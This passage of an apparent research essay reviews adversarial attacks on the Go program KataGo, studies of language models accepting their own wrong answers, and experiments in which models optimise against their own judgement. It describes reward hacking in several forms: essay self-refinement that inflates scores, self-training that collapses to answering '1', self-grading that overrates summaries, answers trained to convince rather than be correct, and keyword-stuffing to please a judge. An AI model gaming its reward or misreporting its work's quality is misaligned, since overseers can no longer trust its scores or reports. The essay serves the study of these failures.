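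| Same program | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which didn't use a loop, KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids. The network had the relevant information and still misjudged the position, so this is a fairly clear weighting error.

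The defences made attacks harder. After the developers added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training, those attackers' win rates fell to 3% and 0%. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but the defences didn't carry over well to new versions of the attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

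The transformer's result shows that convolution isn't the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 visits.

According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against all these attacks almost every time. A person who understands the danger to one loop has no new difficulty with loops of other sizes or in other places, but the programs had to learn such variations more or less separately.

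KataGo did learn from its defeats, but it learned only narrow lessons, and only after other people or programs had found the relevant positions. This is worse than the forum defender's description of an evaluator that catches up as it learns. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited ladders and the attacks on KataGo as examples of imperfections in programs trained this way.

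### Would a team of different players do better?

If a program's self-play opponent shares all its errors, a natural remedy is to make the players differ. *Diversifying AI* (2023) explores this in chess, using AlphaZero, which learns from self-play much as KataGo does. The paper examines why some puzzles are hard for AlphaZero and studies a group of AlphaZero players that learn to play in different ways. It reports "diversity bonuses", or gains from the players' differences.

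A group of programs can solve a puzzle that defeats most of its members as long as one of them finds the answer. That would suggest that the others failed because of what they had learned, not because the puzzle is beyond any program of this type. During a real game, however, the right move isn't known in advance, so the group also needs a way to choose which member to follow. A member that finds the right move is little help if this method overrates a different member.

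The Go results also show that programs trained separately can still share a weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudged loops, so a team of the three might have agreed on the same losing move. Tseng and colleagues suggest training programs against a population of strategies, which might uncover attacks like the loop automatically.

### An opponent searches for something different

A planner searches for plans with a high score, whether or not the score is accurate. An attacker trained against KataGo benefits when KataGo rates its own position highly but is losing, so the attacker's training in effect favours positions where KataGo's evaluation is far off. The attacker doesn't have to represent the error, because it learns from which games it wins.

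That difference explains how KataGo could play 57 million games and almost never run into an error that an outside opponent exploited nearly every time. The defender of the no-exploitation argument was right that a planner may not seek out a flaw in its own judgement. But years of good performance don't show that the flaw is small, or that the planner would detect being led into it.

The attacks also provide little evidence about how often a planner would run into such errors without an opponent. Software that plans delivery routes, for example, has no opponent steering it towards situations it misjudges, unless someone stands to gain by misleading it.

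KataGo's own search contributes to its defeats. The attacker can surround the ring, but KataGo leaves it undefended because its network rates other moves more highly. This is selection within a single decision, since the chosen move ranks first partly because of the error. It is less clear whether KataGo also steers towards rings in ordinary games. Their rarity suggests that any such tendency is weak, and Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that KataGo creates fewer of them when it searches more.

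One of their observations does suggest that stronger play can make a program easier to exploit. Partway through training, their attacker learned to give up most of the board to trap one large group. It began to win consistently against the strongest version of KataGo playing without search, but its win rate against a much weaker, early version fell. The early version didn't seem to understand the trap any better. Wang and colleagues think it survived because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. The stronger version was better at finding moves that gained points, so it made fewer of these defensive moves.

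They also built a position by hand in which Black can always win by connecting its groups one after another. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40% of the games. No attacker chose the moves, but the hand-built position looks quite unlike anything in a normal game.

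## Experiments in which language models check their own answers

The robot planners went wrong through long searches, and KataGo lost because an opponent set traps for it. A shared blind spot could also let errors through when nothing is searching for them. If a language model answers a question once and then judges its answer once, no part of the process favours answers with high scores, so a wrong answer gets through only because the check misses it.

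Developers often expect self-checks to work because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in. But to check the answer "left lung" to a question about an X-ray, a model has to find the same thing in the image that it had to find to answer.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-checking in six vision-language models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question. In a fresh session, it then received the image, the question and its own answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. A separate language model compared the answers with reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 examples.

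On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

A check like this could still be useful if it rejected very few right answers, but the averages imply that the models rejected about 16% of them. In a later experiment with the same models and question sets, about 41% of first answers were right. Out of 100 such answers, the check would pass about 34 right ones and 42 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers would fall only from 59% to 55%. This is close to what happens when an omission is unrelated to the score, and flawed plans are as common among the winners as among all plans.

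All six are small, open-weight models, and much larger ones may do better. Medical images also seem harder. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones.

### Do models favour their own errors?

A model that accepts almost everything will accept its own errors too, so the 71.0% doesn't by itself show a shared blind spot. Jin and colleagues therefore had each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers the six had given, without telling it which model had written them. They then fitted a regression to the 122,364 judgements that allowed for two simpler explanations, that some models accept more answers than others and that some make more convincing mistakes.

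All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The paper reports this effect as an *odds ratio*. If a model accepts an answer with probability p, the odds of acceptance are p/(1 − p), and the ratio is the factor by which these odds rise when the wrong answer is the model's own. It ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Suppose a model would accept another model's wrong answer with 60% probability, which gives odds of 1.5. If the answer were its own, a ratio of 2.32 would raise the probability to about 78%, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise it to about 93%.

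Jin and colleagues tested whether the models favour their own answers regardless of correctness, perhaps because the phrasing is familiar. They had the models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models did favour their own right answers, but their preference for their own wrong answers was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0).

The models differed widely around that average. For Gemma-4-E4B, the preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the larger experiment, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally here. Its leniency may therefore be mostly a general preference for its own output. Rewording an answer before the check might reduce that preference, but it wouldn't help a model that has misread the image.

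### Solving the problem again

If a model accepts the answer it is shown too readily, one remedy is to hide that answer and have the model solve the problem again. Jin and colleagues tried this on wrong answers, and in 79.0% of cases the model gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers, the models repeated the error in 75.7% of cases, gave a different or unclear answer in 16.0%, and found the right answer in 8.3%.

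Most of these errors evidently didn't depend on seeing the earlier answer, but persuasion does play some part. The researchers took 255 pairs of conflicting answers and showed each answer separately to one of the models, Phi-4. It accepted both answers in 73% of the pairs, including 63 of the 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

The models also took some account of the image, since some verdicts changed when the researchers replaced it with the most similar image in the same question set. But 66.4% of false acceptances and 70.4% of correct acceptances stayed the same, so the influence of the image barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Some verdicts may have stayed the same because the replacement image showed the same condition.

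An unreliable check can do more damage if the model uses it as feedback. In another experiment, each model answered a question, judged its answer, read its own verdict and explanation, and answered again, for up to five turns. When the first answer was wrong, the models ended up accepting a wrong answer in 66.9% to 96.0% of cases, depending on the question set. They corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of these initially wrong answers. Average accuracy over all answers fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

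### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may accept its own error because it lacks the knowledge to detect it, or because it has that knowledge and doesn't use it. Having the model check its own answer can help only in the second case.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates lacking the knowledge to correct an error from failing to use that knowledge, by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error in the first version has the knowledge to correct it in the second.

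Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

where A_own is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer after an error in its own reply, and A_user is the share after the same error in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%.

Across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, the average was 64.5%. The tasks ranged from trivial questions, such as sums, to multi-step mathematics problems. A further test on logic and object tracking gave an average of 62.8%.

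Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The word contains no information about what is wrong, so the models must already have had the knowledge they then used.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical example contains no word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that might introduce a correction. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of those examples were not about mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, so the training probably taught it to use knowledge it already had.

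Reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% average does not describe them well.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each error, he recorded the model's internal activity h at the last piece of the wrong text, then averaged the difference between the two versions:

d = average of (h_own − h_user)

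Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processed errors in its own replies made it correct more of them. A random change of the same size generally had little effect. The difference d that Tsui computed from one set of problems also worked on the other two sets, so it doesn't seem to encode the content of particular errors. It may reflect where the error appears in the conversation as well as whose error it is, because the two always changed together.

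The second premise of the no-exploitation argument was that an evaluator can use any feature available to the proposer. Here the same network could certainly use its knowledge to catch the error, but whether it did depended on whether the error appeared in its own reply.

### How much of the problem is unused knowledge?

Tsui inserted errors that the models would often not have made themselves. A model whose answer contains "1 + 1 = 3" only because a researcher put it there has the knowledge needed to avoid that error, but such knowledge may be missing when a model makes an error of its own.

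Tsui checked this with mathematical and factual errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower limit on how often the models had knowledge they didn't use, since a model can also fail to use what it knows about a user's error. But it is far below what the 64.5% might suggest. For most real errors, the experiment doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

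Jin and colleagues provide a second kind of evidence, from a check called MirageCheck that uses the same model throughout. It reconsiders only the answers that the model has accepted:

1. In a new session, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, which supplies a rival.
2. It turns the disagreement into one neutral question about the image. If the answers were "left lung" and "right lung", it might ask which side the shadow is on.
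3. Another session sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records an observation.
4. A final session sees the observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if this is the original answer.

In the paper's main results, models using MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% under the best competing method. That is a gain of 19.4 points, though elsewhere the paper gives it as 14.6. A check can accept fewer wrong answers just by rejecting more answers overall, so a fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On this measure, guessing scores 50%, the plain check scored about 55.5%, and MirageCheck scored 61.2%.

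On one question set, the model accepted 40.3% of wrong answers, down from 72.5%, but rejected 31.4% of right answers, up from 14.8%. Balanced accuracy still improved there, whereas withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random slightly reduced it. The model had no outside help, so some of the knowledge it needed must already have been available to it.

MirageCheck's gain doesn't show that the remaining errors come from missing knowledge, because a better question might have uncovered more. In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models to check whether a marked region lay in, say, the left or right half of an image, and gave them the coordinate that determines the answer. The models returned a correct verdict in 57.3% of attempts, up from 48.3% without the coordinate. Even their readable verdicts were wrong about four times in ten, so these models often failed to use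 a decisive fact they had been given.

In the five-turn correction loop, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. It prevented the models from making their answers worse but led to few new correct answers.

Reasoning for longer can also help a model use knowledge it would otherwise leave unused. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade 1,860 steps in proofs that three leading models had written for recent competition problems, then asked 29 models to grade the same steps. For one of these models, gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts barely helped, presumably because the verdicts contained many of the same mistakes. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a 0–100 scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones.

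### Do different models miss the same errors?

When the knowledge really is missing, a different model might supply it, provided that it doesn't have the same gap.

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both will fail on only one input in a million. Some engineers therefore proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

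Language models have more in common than those students, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarises an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one collection of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

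*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the mistakes of two models overlap, allowing for their accuracy. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own. A developer who replaces self-review with review by a similar model may therefore keep much of the bias of self-review.

Song compared self-review and cross-model review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, and several models then reviewed it. For any two reviews, Song divided the number of findings they shared by the number that either had made:

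| Reviews compared | Shared findings |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, two reviews in the original sessions | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4, two reviews | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two reviews | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, two reviews in fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Different models overlapped less in which errors they found, but still a good deal. In one pair of reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96 together.

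Two fresh reviews by Claude found only 64 errors between them, so adding GPT-5.4 was clearly more useful than asking Claude twice. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap with Claude, but on its own it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

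These results deserve some caution. Song worked alone, could not check most of the Claude reviews against the original output, and excluded one run of doubtful origin. The number of errors Claude found in a fresh review ranged from 29 to 56 across runs. A program matched findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The overlap between reviews also depends partly on how many errors each reviewer finds.

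### Models that are not most lenient towards themselves

Models don't always accept their own errors. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had four models rewrite questions and their supporting passages, in most cases so that the passage no longer supported an answer. Each model then judged the quality of all the rewrites. On one set, the average pass rate was 91.0% when models judged their own rewrites and 82.1% when they judged one another's. But Claude-4-Sonnet passed only 75.7% of its own, compared with 97.3% in the corresponding cross-model comparison.

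That result shows that a model can judge its own answers strictly, but not that its judgements are accurate. If other models were right to pass more rewrites, some of Claude-4-Sonnet's rejections were mistakes. The pass rates alone don't show whether they were, because they combine good and bad rewrites.

*Hard2Verify* does measure accuracy, at least for proofs. It used proofs written by three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors least often in its own, as expected if writing and checking share a blind spot. But GPT-5 also caught errors least often in Gemini's proofs, so those errors may have been subtler. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught errors most often in Claude Sonnet 4's proofs. The regression by Jin and colleagues has to adjust for how convincing each model's mistakes are, because otherwise a model that makes subtle mistakes can look lenient towards itself.

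Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They also found that the better a model was at solving problems, the harder its errors were to detect. Better solvers were generally better checkers too, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, checking improved little until a model was already good at solving problems.

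As a planner that judges its own plans becomes more capable, it checks them better, but its mistakes also become harder to catch. Large models can do much better than the small ones in the medical experiments. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual proof steps, while GPT-4.1 reached only 56.2%. The weakest checkers approved nearly every step.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the three proof-writing models usually graded more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Checking therefore seems easier than solving, even for hard proofs. But a model may still miss most of its errors, since it can score well on a mostly correct proof by approving every step.

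### Errors that consist of something missing

A false statement gives a checker something to examine. When a necessary step is absent, the checker has to think of it first.

Song's planted errors included both kinds. In four of the experimental conditions, models found 35% to 58% of the factual errors, depending on the reviewer, but only 14% to 21% of the errors in which a required function was missing and 9% to 26% of those in which the work failed to deal with its context. GPT-5.4 did best on every type, but even it had great difficulty with missing functions. The comparison isn't perfect, because Song's matching program gives credit for naming the right line, which may be easier when the error is something written on that line.

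Pandit and colleagues describe two cases in which the model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step in a proof without noticing that it was incomplete. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held generally but had shown it for only one input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided the problem into cases and left one out.

These errors are similar to omission errors but may not strictly be omission errors, because a model that overlooks a missing case may still be able to represent it. For example, it might identify the gap immediately if asked what happens when the number is even.

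### From answers to plans

This difficulty is hard to study with exam questions. To test the host who had never heard of the guest's allergy, a researcher might ask whether pesto is safe for someone with a nut allergy. But the question mentions the allergy, which the host didn't know about, so a host who answers correctly could still have planned the wrong dinner.

The medical questions have the same limitation. Each asks about something that the question writer considered important, and someone has already recorded the right answer. A planner has to decide for itself what to ask about its plan. It might correctly check the cost, the timing and the number of guests, but never consider how the plan affects the neighbours.

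Static question sets also can't show whether a search would favour the errors that a check misses. The models in these experiments didn't generate thousands of answers and keep the highest-scoring one. A planner that compared many candidates might select mistakes quite different from the ordinary ones these models made. Measuring that requires an experiment in which a model repeatedly optimises its output against its own score.

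Plans can also fail at several points. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a check catches 29% of flaws, as in the medical experiments. The chance that at least one flaw remains is about 30%, compared with 40% without the check. If the same blind spot affects several steps, the flaws won't be independent and this calculation doesn't hold.

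Carrying out a plan, unlike taking an exam, can reveal errors that the planner's own check missed, as replanning did for the robots. This helps only if the errors have visible consequences while there is still time to change the plan.

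## Experiments in which a language model optimises against its own judgement

A single self-check does not favour the answers that it wrongly accepts, but some researchers have built set-ups that do. One model produces the outputs and also supplies the score, the process pushes that score up, and the researchers measure quality separately. Four questions help to compare the results:

1. Did the score rise while true quality fell or stood still?
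2. Did the model have to represent the error for this to happen?
3. Did the pressure act within one conversation or through changes to the model's weights?
4. Would a separate judge have caught the bad outputs?

### One model as author and judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit 23 college application essays written by people. Under one prompt, the model acted as a judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Under another, it acted as the author and rewrote the essay in response. Both prompts contained the same marking guide, covering grammar, depth, detail and style. After five rounds, three human annotators used the same guide to score each version without seeing the other versions of that essay.

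GPT-3.5 and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose well above the human scores, and in the last round the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay in a fresh session, with no record of the earlier rounds, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. So the same weights could judge the essays reasonably well, but something about the conversation made the scores less accurate.

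To test the effect of context, Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, either one or three. The gap between the judge's scores and the humans' was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and largest when both saw three. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even if the judge saw more, so a long history alone may not make a judge generous. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both roles to misread the marking guide in the same way. That would explain the pattern, but the evidence comes from only 23 essays.

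GPT-4 also overrated its essays, though by less, and human scores rose for later versions of the essays. Larger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The procedure never discarded a draft for scoring badly. The author followed the judge's advice, and the model didn't have to represent any mistake as long as both roles favoured the same changes.

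The effect ended with the conversation because nothing altered the model's weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes such failures during use from failures that arise in training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which an optimiser rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The optimiser detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, so it made the model wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The optimiser was targeting a weighting error, since it represented the feature that the judge overrated and added more of it.

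### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a model's own answers as its training signal. The model writes 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. Software treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest. It then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely. Training never uses the real answer. The signal is useful at first because the most common of 32 answers is right more often than a single answer.

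On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. At its best, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new competition problems. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with "1", along with some meaningless text.

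By then the reward was close to its maximum, because 32 solutions that all end in "1" agree perfectly. Giving the same answer to every problem is the best possible strategy under this reward. Similarly, raising the proxy on the recommendation website described earlier first helped and later did harm.

The model didn't need to represent that "1" was wrong. But the original model had the knowledge to do better, so this isn't a clear omission error. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on fixed labels taken from the original model's majority answers, accuracy rose by a similar amount and training was much more stable. An unchanged copy of the model was therefore a better judge than the model in training.

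*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that models that had collapsed under majority-vote training did about as well as before on programming and general-knowledge tests. Their reasoning stayed largely orderly, but they kept inserting an incorrect final answer that matched the one in their other solutions.

### How weight updates turn an error into a habit

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority-vote training does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that a solution ends in the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty that holds the model close to its previous version. If each round of training reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the new probability would be

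p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the answer starts at 40%, it rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but not as far. The formula gives the same increase whether or not the answer is right.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, it became more confident without any such change.

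This explains how training can entrench an error the model already makes, but not why the model came to answer "1" to everything, which the original model didn't do. That probably happened because the model uses the same weights for every problem. If "1" wins the vote on one problem, the update can make "1" slightly more likely on others, where it may then win more votes.

Each update also changes which outputs the next update can reward. Suppose a trick appears in one answer out of 1,000 and gets a reward of 1, while ordinary answers get 0. By the formula above, seven rounds with β = 1 would bring the trick to about half of all answers. More extreme versions, which the original model would almost never have produced, may then become common enough to be rewarded too. The stacking robot's search also builds on its earlier batches, but it starts over with each new plan, whereas the changes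 to a trained model persist in every later conversation.

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues found that training stayed stable for 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, a model soon settles on one answer to each, so all its solutions agree and it has nothing left to learn. A steady supply of new problems favours a rule that produces agreement on every problem.

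In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them made the model more confident in those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved. Reinforcing particular errors evidently doesn't always make a model worse at other problems.

### Confidence as a reward

Other methods reward a model for being confident. One such reward, *self-certainty*, measures how far the model's next-word predictions are from treating all words as equally likely, averaged over the answer. He et al. compared it with majority voting and three other confidence rewards, and all five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated text is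 easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings He et al. found, training still collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

*Two is better than one* (2026) reports that training on self-certainty alone reduced a model's answers to templates of about 100 tokens (words or parts of words). In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a penalty for drifting from the original model slowed the decline on programming tasks but didn't prevent it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only one tested model, a small one specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under majority voting. Even that model collapsed after about 200 updates when self-certainty was the reward.

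Some training runs stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse for three passes through the easiest third of the DAPO problems, though they warn that longer training might still cause it. *Two is better than one* combines self-certainty with agreement between answers and says this avoids collapse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses the model's confidence selectively, to make the gains last. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes it as unsettled when training without correct answers works.

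The most encouraging result comes from Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He et al. trained models on their own verdicts about whether their expressions reached the target. After around 200 updates, the verdicts became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own checking. They then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. A version that followed instructions well went from just over 60% accuracy to over 80%. Even though the check was easy, the weaker base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

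### Training a model to pass its own review

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure.

When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their score on ROUGE, an outside measure, was about 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, the ROUGE score reached about 0.20. The model overrated its summaries by 0.92 when its grades determined the reward, and still by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. ROUGE counts words shared with a reference summary, so it is a crude guide to quality. The model also didn't need to find a summary that its judgement overrated, because it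 could write a high grade under any summary.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to produce answers that it would itself accept. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, in a format that left it little room to reason, and then judged each answer without seeing the correct solution. Training paired accepted answers with rejected ones and made the accepted kind more likely. Only about a fifth of the answers were right, so many pairs probably contained two wrong answers, and in those pairs training favoured the more plausible one.

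After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers to new problems, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%. A copy of the judge from before training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 89% instead of 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the judge's scores didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

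A judge's approval rate can exceed the true accuracy only if it accepts wrong answers, so

approval rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model that is right 20% of the time can overstate its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, compared with 16 for a model that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it began with 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only about 9 points. The large gap therefore came from a task that Zhou had made artificially hard. Even in hard conditions, the gap did not always appear. When Gemma-3-12B played both roles, its approval rate rose in three of five training runs.

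Zhou also tested selection without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. The model's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points for the program it selected from the 16. The selected programs were no worse than the others, with a true success rate of 29% compared with 27%, but the model greatly overrated them, much as one would expect from the optimizer's curse.

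### Would a separate judge have caught it?

Zhou showed the answers from the mathematics experiment to other models. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers produced before training and 92% of those produced after it. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 57% to 77%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 48% to 57%, and the model also accepted fewer right answers than before. When Zhou accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it, 65% of wrong answers still passed on average.

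Some of these convincing errors were new. On 255 problems, all three models accepted the trained model's wrong answer but hadn't all accepted the earlier answer. On 117 of those, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

Training against all three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that they jointly accepted from 41% to 73%. A fourth model that had taken no part in training also accepted wrong answers more often.

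Changing how the judge worked helped far more than changing which model did the judging. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%. So it could catch nearly all these errors, but often failed to when it started from the answer it was judging. Zhou then trained a model using a check in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer. This check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the trained model's accuracy hardly improved.

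Such a check works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first reduced overrating in an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In the medical experiments described earlier, models that attempted a problem again usually repeated their mistake.

Cruder tricks are easier for another model to detect. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to get high scores from a small judge with long, repetitive replies, but these worked less well on Claude-4.5-Opus, which was not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used written criteria to score answers. With a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while scores from a panel of models from other families levelled off. Even with a stronger judge in training, judges that used the criteria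 preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that didn't use them preferred the original model's. Different judges can therefore miss the same flaws because they use the same criteria.

A judge that catches errors may still be a poor source of reward. *RLVP* (2026) used the same model as agent and critic. The critic almost never noticed when the agent overwrote a file without reading it, even when given the rules, and larger critics did no better. In another test, the critic caught every violation but also wrongly flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour, and training on its verdicts achieved nothing. A simple programmed rule worked in every run.

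Designers can also keep some outside evidence in the reward. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses a copy of the model as the critic but adds the critic's score to a reward for correct answers. The score then helps to choose between lines of reasoning that earn the same reward for correctness. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a separately trained critic with frozen weights gave a useful signal as the only reward, but some of those runs lasted only 40 updates, far fewer than majority voting took to collapse on DAPO.

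| Experiment | Did the score rise without better quality? | Did the model have to represent the error? | Where did the pressure act? | Would a separate judge have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay editing with GPT-3.5 | Yes, and quality fell in the last round | No | One conversation | Yes, even the same model in a fresh session |
| Rewriting instructions for a judge | Yes, through empty boilerplate | It represented the overrated keywords | Saved instructions | Not tested |
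| Majority-vote training on DAPO | Yes, after early gains | No | Weights | Very probably, since every answer was "1" |
| Confidence rewards | Yes, after early gains | No | Weights | Probably, where answers became very short or repetitive |
| Self-grading of summaries | Yes | No, high grades were enough | Weights | Yes, an outside measure showed the gap |
| Self-judged mathematics | Yes, accuracy stayed flat | No | Weights | Often not, unless it solved the problem first |
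| Choosing the best of 16 programs | Yes, success barely changed | No | Selection among finished answers | Only partly, since a larger judge also overrated them |
| Self-checked Countdown | Only the verdicts worsened, and only briefly | Not applicable | Weights | Not needed in the end |

### What if the score was the goal all along?

A defender of the no-exploitation view could accept all these results, because Turner's claim doesn't cover systems whose only aim is a high score. In the training experiments, software changes the weights to raise the score, so a high score is the goal by design.

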